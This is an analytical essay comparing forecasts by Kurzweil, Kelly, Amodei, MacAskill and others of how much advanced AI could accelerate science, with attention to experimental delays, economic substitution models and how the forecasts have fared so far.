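Forecasters have disagreed much more about the limit set by waiting for experiments than about the limits set by heat or the speed of light. In the best-known early forecast, however, the author wondered whether a superintelligence might find a way around the speed of light.

### Kurzweil and the speed of light

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that by 2045 they would have changed life so deeply that people today can't picture the result. He called this change the singularity. His *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) compared it to the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside.

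Kurzweil expected intelligence to spread from Earth into space, at a rate that depended on whether the speed of light really is a limit. He mentioned wormholes (hypothetical tunnels between distant places) and signs that a constant of nature had changed. In 2004 two physicists at Los Alamos studied data from Oklo in Gabon, where underground uranium had formed a natural nuclear reactor about two billion years ago. Their analysis suggested that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electric forces and depends on the speed of light, had since changed by about four parts in 100 million. Kurzweil reasoned that if some natural condition can alter the speed of light, engineers might learn to alter it much more.

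That evidence has not held up. Other physicists soon reanalysed Oklo and found no clear change, and in 2021 German physicists comparing atomic clocks found none to within a few parts in a billion billion per year. Even a change of the size first reported would shorten a signal's journey of more than four years from Proxima Centauri by only about five seconds. Kurzweil claimed only that a future civilisation would use a way round the limit if one existed.

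### Kelly's calendar time and Anissimov's reply

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked "thinkism" in The Technium in late 2008. He was answering a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly replies that people who believe this confuse intelligence with work. Experiments on living things take "calendar time", meaning days, months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He allows that a computer could simulate a cell very fast, but says people would still have to check the simulation against real cells at the speed of real cells.

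Kelly's other example is particle physics. He says that without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new". That is too strong, since theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, 48 years before the Large Hadron Collider found it. But they needed the collider to find out whether it existed and which of their dozens of published predictions of its mass was right. Physicists a thousand times smarter might have produced better theories sooner, and perhaps designed a cheaper collider.

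Kelly expects a superintelligence to speed up science significantly, but he does not estimate by how much. He firmly predicts only that there will be no flood of discoveries within the first day or year.

Michael Anissimov, a writer on future technology, answered him in *Think Twice* (2013). He divides the dispute into two questions: how much information a given conclusion requires, and whether experiments can run faster than people are used to.

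On the first, Anissimov points to inventions that people could have made much earlier. The ancient Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew one until 1783. He also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. The balloon is good evidence that people overlook what existing knowledge allows. The portrait is weaker evidence, because the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like. Picking one face out of a thousand familiar ones takes only ten bits, but no viewer could have worked out a stranger's features from those 42 pixels.

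On the second question, Anissimov suggests making experiments faster, smaller and more numerous, and choosing them better. Instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, an experimenter could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber and run thousands of trials in the time of one. His estimate is about right, since a 56-metre fall takes 3.4 seconds and a fall of a hundredth of a millimetre takes 1.4 milliseconds, which makes the small version about 2,400 times faster. He also describes a robot that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

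Shrinking an experiment makes it faster when the time it takes depends on distance, as it does for falling objects or chemicals that have to mix, but a cell takes about as long to divide in a tiny chamber as in a large dish. Anissimov thinks artificial chemical networks could imitate a cell's processes at higher speed. Somebody would still have to confirm that the imitation behaves like the cell, and Kelly made the same point about simulations.

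As historical evidence that research can speed up, he cites the Second World War, when he thinks innovation went three or four times as fast as before, though he calls this figure subjective. Two of his examples began before the war. British engineers demonstrated radar in 1935, and a German jet first flew a few days before the fighting started.

### Bostrom's fast minds

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described how the same mismatch would look to a machine in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A mind running a million times faster than a human one could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day, and everything outside it would seem to happen very slowly. Even to a mind ten thousand times faster than a human one, a dropped teacup would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor.

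Bostrom concluded that a fast mind would prefer to work with digital objects and other fast minds. When it had to handle matter, it might use microscopic tools, because small limbs can move faster than large ones. The physics is sound, and the argument gives a reason to expect uneven progress, since a fast mind would be drawn to mathematics and software rather than medical trials. The argument doesn't include an estimate of how much of science a mind could do through digital work alone.

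Anissimov puts more emphasis on speed itself. He imagines a superintelligence that has decades to think in the time a neuron takes to fire. Elsewhere he gives its speed as ten million times that of a human. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, so at that speed the machine would have about three hours to think rather than decades.

### Altman and all of physics

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has made the most sweeping claim about discovery. His essay *The Intelligence Age*, as quoted by Capital Brief, lists "the discovery of all of physics" among triumphs that will eventually become commonplace, though he says they will come incrementally. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes his confident statement that "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems."

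In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman says he would love to ask the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a theory of everything, but doesn't expect it to have the answer. He doubts that it could even determine whether such a theory exists. He was more optimistic by September 2025, when he suggested to the physicist David Deutsch that language models might solve quantum gravity within a few years, as SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports.

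These statements are consistent, since the first AGI might fail where a later one succeeds. But Altman does not explain where the evidence to choose between rival theories of quantum gravity would come from, and no measurement could show that nothing was left to discover.

Altman seems to expect experiments to continue. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in October 2025, Tyler Cowen asked him what the head of a laboratory should do with GPT-6. Altman suggested typing in the current research questions and said the model might respond with an idea or an experiment to run.

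### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is the most careful treatment of these limits by the head of an AI company. Amodei asks what happens after the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks, direct experiments, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He borrows from economics to ask what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots.

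Amodei names five limits. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and machinery can only go so fast and many experiments must be done in sequence. The second is a shortage of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a larger accelerator built sooner. The third is what he calls intrinsic complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now, which is consistent with forecast length growing only logarithmically with the precision of the initial measurements.

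The fourth limit comes from people, and includes laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone. The last is physical law, including the speed of light and the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Amodei treats physical law as the only absolute limit, though it is also the furthest from being reached, since today's chips use hundreds of thousands of times that minimum energy. He expects the other limits to weaken over time. For example, an AI might invent a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals.

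For biology and medicine, he predicts that powerful AI will deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He bases this on the history of biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which he takes as a sign that skill matters more than luck. He also argues that many could have come years earlier and that most don't depend on one another, so many AI researchers could pursue such discoveries at the same time.

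Another possible explanation for the repeated successes is that a scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money, equipment and students for the next. Amodei also oversimplifies his main example of a late discovery. He says that biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Japanese researchers noticed the odd repeated DNA in 1987 but did not know what it did. Francisco Mojica, a Spanish microbiologist, worked out that it was a defence by comparing it with known viral sequences, and several journals rejected his paper before one published it in 2005. That part fits Amodei's case very well, because the answer was in existing data. But biologists needed an experiment in 2007 to confirm the defence, and they did not find a further molecule that the editing tool requires until 2011, so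 nobody could have built the tool in 1990 by reasoning alone.

Amodei is "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years in five to ten. Both would be speed-ups of about a hundredfold or more, so his objection is to the short time and not to the factor. He thinks of experiments as a fixed delay. If *L* is the delay, *W* the number of years of ordinary work and *s* the speed-up, the time needed is

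*L* + *W*/*s*.

With a delay of four years and a thousandfold speed-up, 100 years of progress takes 4.1 years and 1,000 years of progress takes five. This works only if the delay stays the same when there is ten times as much to discover, so Amodei relies on most discoveries being independent. The delay could be severe for research on ageing, because only about four experiments that each last a mouse's lifetime can be run in sequence in ten years, and none can be finished in one.

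His list of likely results goes beyond the trends he cites. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen about 2 per cent a year, and says this puts people on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate deaths would indeed fall by about 78 per cent between 2024 and 2100. But he also thinks reductions of 95 per cent or more are possible, which would take nearly 150 years on the same trend. He also expects the human lifespan to double, though he adds in a footnote that nobody may be able to tell within the ten years that it has happened.

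Some critics think Amodei is too cautious because he describes AI only slightly better than the best scientists, when later systems could be far more capable and have far more computing power. They ask how anyone can be confident that such systems would find no way around a given delay. Amodei accepts that AI will probably help build better AI, but he expects each further gain in intelligence to matter less, because other things will be in short supply.

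Ageing research partly supports both sides. Checking that a blood test measures ageing need not take decades, because UK Biobank stored blood from about 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010 and has followed their health since. An AI could look for a test in samples whose donors' later illnesses are already on record. But it could not tell from those samples whether a drug that improves the test result also lengthens life. Some heart-rhythm drugs, for example, improved a warning sign but killed patients. The critics are right that the delay can be greatly shortened, but they have not shown that it can be eliminated.

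In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei repeats his definition of powerful AI and again expects about a century of progress in a decade. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* reports that he thinks such AI is just a few years away.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse reach a similar speed-up for technology in general by a different route, starting from growth rates. The number of human researchers rises about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows 25-fold a year, or 2,400 per cent, which is 600 times the rate for human researchers. Once AI contributes as much thinking as people do, total research effort should grow enormously.

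They allow for two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. In their model, a century of progress in ten years requires about 600 times as much research effort. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. At 4 per cent a year, effort grows about fiftyfold in a century, so the later discoveries require about fifty times the present effort. Making them ten times as fast requires at least ten times more than that, or at least 500 times the present effort.

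The model treats research as pure thinking, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge. To allow for experiments and equipment, they round the 600 up to 1,000 and then assume that ten times more is necessary, for a total of 10,000. Their low projection for the decade after AI matches human researchers is a ten-millionfold increase, which leaves plenty to spare. (They later give the low projection as ten billion, but the growth rates in their own table produce ten million.)

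They have three reasons for thinking the allowance is large enough. The simplest is that progress is averaged over all fields, so mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in medicine and particle physics. That is true of the average, but if half of science stood still, the other half would have to advance 200 years in ten, and that would not help a patient waiting for a cure. They also expect AI researchers to reuse old data and replace many experiments with simulations. Finally, they argue that when experiments are scarce, it becomes worthwhile to devote the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to planning the best ones, and to build more laboratories and robots.

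These are good reasons to expect more from each experiment, but they don't establish a factor of ten. Whether any fixed factor is enough depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

### Substitutes or complements

Economists call two things substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as gas can for coal in heating a house. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like pilots and planes. A standard formula covers both cases. Let *T* be the amount of thinking, *X* the number of experiments and *Y* the resulting progress, all equal to 1 today. Then

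*Y* = [*aT*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*X*^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where *a* is the weight on thinking and ρ sets how easily one replaces the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A value above 1 means substitutes and a value below 1 means complements.

Suppose that thinking and experiments have equal weight, that thinking increases a thousandfold, and that the number of experiments stays the same. If σ is 2, so that ρ is ½, then

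*Y* = (½√1,000 + ½)² ≈ 266.

If σ is ½, so that ρ is −1, then

*Y* = 1 / (½/1,000 + ½) ≈ 1.998.

The same increase in thinking speeds up progress 266-fold in one case and not quite twofold in the other, where no amount of thinking can double the rate of progress. With the second case's value of σ, the formula is Amdahl's law, so anyone who applies that law to science has already assumed that the inputs are complements.

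The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With equal weights it is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when σ is 0.8, and 512 when σ is 0.9. Two economists who agree that thinking and experiments are complements could therefore still disagree about whether AI can speed up science by a factor of at most 2 or at most 512.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold allowance fits the borderline case, where σ is 1 and the formula becomes *Y* = *T*^*a* × *X*^(1−*a*). If thinking has three-quarters of the weight, a 10,000-fold increase in thinking gives a 1,000-fold increase in effective effort, because 10,000^¾ is 1,000. If thinking has half the weight, the same gain requires a millionfold increase, which even their low projection covers. But if σ is ½ and the weights are equal, no increase in thinking is enough on its own, and the number of experiments has to grow at least 500-fold.

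Nobody seems to have estimated σ for thinking and physical experiments, but there are estimates for related questions. For labour and machinery in American manufacturing, Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) found values between 0.5 and 0.7, which makes the two complements. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) studied researchers and computing power at four AI companies, where experiments run on computers and usually involve training a model. One version of their analysis gave about 2.6, meaning the two are strong substitutes. In the other, they used the same data but assumed that useful experiments must keep pace with the size of the largest models. That version gave about zero, meaning that thinking can't replace computing power at all.

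The value may also vary across science and over time. It is presumably high for a question that old records can answer and close to zero for one that requires a new telescope. Replacing one thing with another is usually easier when people have years to redesign their methods, which is why Amodei expects most of the limits he describes to weaken.

### Narayanan's speed limit

A month after MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, the magazine *Asterisk* published *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. They discuss a different kind of limit. Narayanan believes that AI systems will have to learn many tasks by doing them in real organisations, where they meet unusual cases that their developers didn't foresee. This takes time, and people may not want a system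 to practise on them.

Cotra thinks that skills may transfer. An AI that had played ten million rounds of various video games might need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of ten million. Narayanan agrees that this would count against his view, as would a convincing simulation of the real world. As evidence that today's models lack context, he plays rock-paper-scissors with them and lets them go first. He wins every time, and they sometimes reply that he must be good at reading robot minds. The test is small, and he says that a newer model at least noticed he was choosing his moves to beat it.

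Narayanan's argument is about using AI, and it applies more to some laboratories than others. He stresses that learning by trial and error is hardest where mistakes have serious consequences. An AI can learn quickly by testing mixtures in droplets, because a wrong choice wastes a few minutes and almost no material, but choosing the wrong dose for a patient may kill someone. His speed limit is therefore much stronger for medicine than for chemistry. He gives no number for it, but he expects AI to transform the economy gradually over decades.

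Cotra replies that they are asking different questions. Narayanan asks when AI will have reached every job, including those in the most cautious professions, while she asks where the first enormous effects will appear. The distinction also matters for science, since one field could advance quickly while researchers in most others waited for results.

### What the Dyson sphere leaves out

Cotra has also made a bolder forecast, which the research institute Epoch AI quotes in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). She expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to improve themselves and develop new technology. Within a year or two, she writes, they will probably have "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI find it plausible that AIs could quickly become much better than human experts. But they object that forecasters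 study how capable the AIs will be and hardly ever study how difficult the technologies are. Almost nobody who predicts a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around a star, has estimated how much work it would take to build one.

They propose choosing one technology, defining it exactly, stating assumptions about the AIs' number, speed and tools, and then estimating how long the AIs would take to build it. The estimate would be useful even though a superintelligence would be smarter than the assumed AIs. If a billion AIs as good as human experts could build the technology in a few years, smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs probably couldn't, people would at least know what the extra intelligence would have to achieve.

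A ten-tonne spacecraft at 99 per cent of the speed of light has about 5.5 × 10²¹ joules of kinetic energy, roughly as much energy as the world now uses in nine years. Physics allows this, but the AIs would first need a much larger energy supply. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robots and found that the system could double in size within weeks. Denain and Ho cite his work as the only public example of the kind they want. Doubling every month would multiply the energy supply a thousandfold in ten months. Much of the difficulty would then be in getting the robots and in building the engine, for which there is no tested design.

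Denain and Ho defend this sort of work with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. His equation gives the ratio of a rocket's starting mass to its final mass as *e*^(Δ*v*/*u*), where Δ*v* is the total change of speed required and *u* is the speed of the exhaust. Reaching orbit requires a Δ*v* of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to air resistance and gravity. Burning hydrogen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must start about 8.5 times as heavy as it finishes. With gunpowder, the exhaust speed is about 1 kilometre a second, so the ratio would be about 12,000.

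This is a good example of a discovery made by calculating from known laws. It supports Kelly equally well, because engineers could not learn from Tsiolkovsky's equation how to build an engine that wouldn't explode, and they fired the Saturn V's engines thousands of times to find out. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful examples, and say that such studies are better at showing that something can be built than when it will be.

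The table sets these forecasts side by side.

| Forecaster | Limit named | Implied speed-up | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Speed of light, perhaps avoidable | Life beyond recognition by 2045 | Growth of computing; disputed signs of a changing constant |
| Kelly, in The Technium | Calendar time of experiments | Significant, no figure | Cells and colliders |
| Anissimov, in *Think Twice* | Information needed; pace of experiments | No overall figure; ten experiments might replace a thousand | Late inventions, wartime research, laboratory robots |
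| Bostrom, 2014 | Slowness of the outside world | A thousand years of thought in a day | Speed of electronics |
| Altman, 2024–25 | None for physics | No figure; quantum gravity perhaps within years | Past success of deep learning |
| Amodei | Outside world, data, complexity, people, physical law | About tenfold in biology | History of biological discoveries |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Diminishing returns, experiments, equipment | Tenfold or more | AI growth trends and an economic model |
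| Narayanan, with Cotra | Learning through real use | Gradual change over decades | Unreliable AI agents |
| Cotra, as Epoch AI quotes her | None in the passage | Near-light-speed craft in a year or two | Size and speed of the AI population |
| Denain and Ho, of Epoch AI | Difficulty of each technology | No figure | Earlier engineering studies |

### Scoring the forecasts

Most of these forecasts count from the arrival of an AI that does not yet exist, so few of the forecast periods have ended. Amodei thought in 2024 that powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026. Even if it had arrived on 1 January 2026, the five to ten years he forecast would not end before 2031.

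The scenario that Kelly mocked has partly come true. AlphaFold can predict most proteins' shapes in minutes, and biologists now use AI to design new proteins and order them from companies. Nobody has obtained a self-assembling factory this way, so Kelly was right about that step, although he treated every step as equally far-fetched.

Anissimov expected automation to multiply experiments, and Recursion's robots have done that. But the company has had to wait for results from patients, which is the kind of delay Kelly had in mind.

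MacAskill and Moorhouse were too cautious about how fast AI would improve. They cited a finding that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. METR, which measures this, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure. The tasks are mostly software work, so these results support the forecast of more thinking but don't test the allowance for experiments.

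In October 2025 Altman said that GPT-5 showed a "glimmer" of new science and that there was a chance GPT-6 could "really do it". He also said, correctly, that laboratories would not have GPT-6 that year. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. His claim about new science is harder to judge, partly because no outcome could prove "a chance" wrong. OpenAI's strongest published evidence is its 722 mathematical manuscripts, but a different model produced them, and mathematics needs no experiments.

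Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if, in 2025 or 2026, there was a general personal assistant that could send emails, book flights and work well enough for him to want it. He said that it would be "a big shift". Companies now sell assistants that attempt all of these tasks, starting with OpenAI's ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The remaining question is whether they are reliable enough for Narayanan to want one, and the period Cotra named ends in less than three months.
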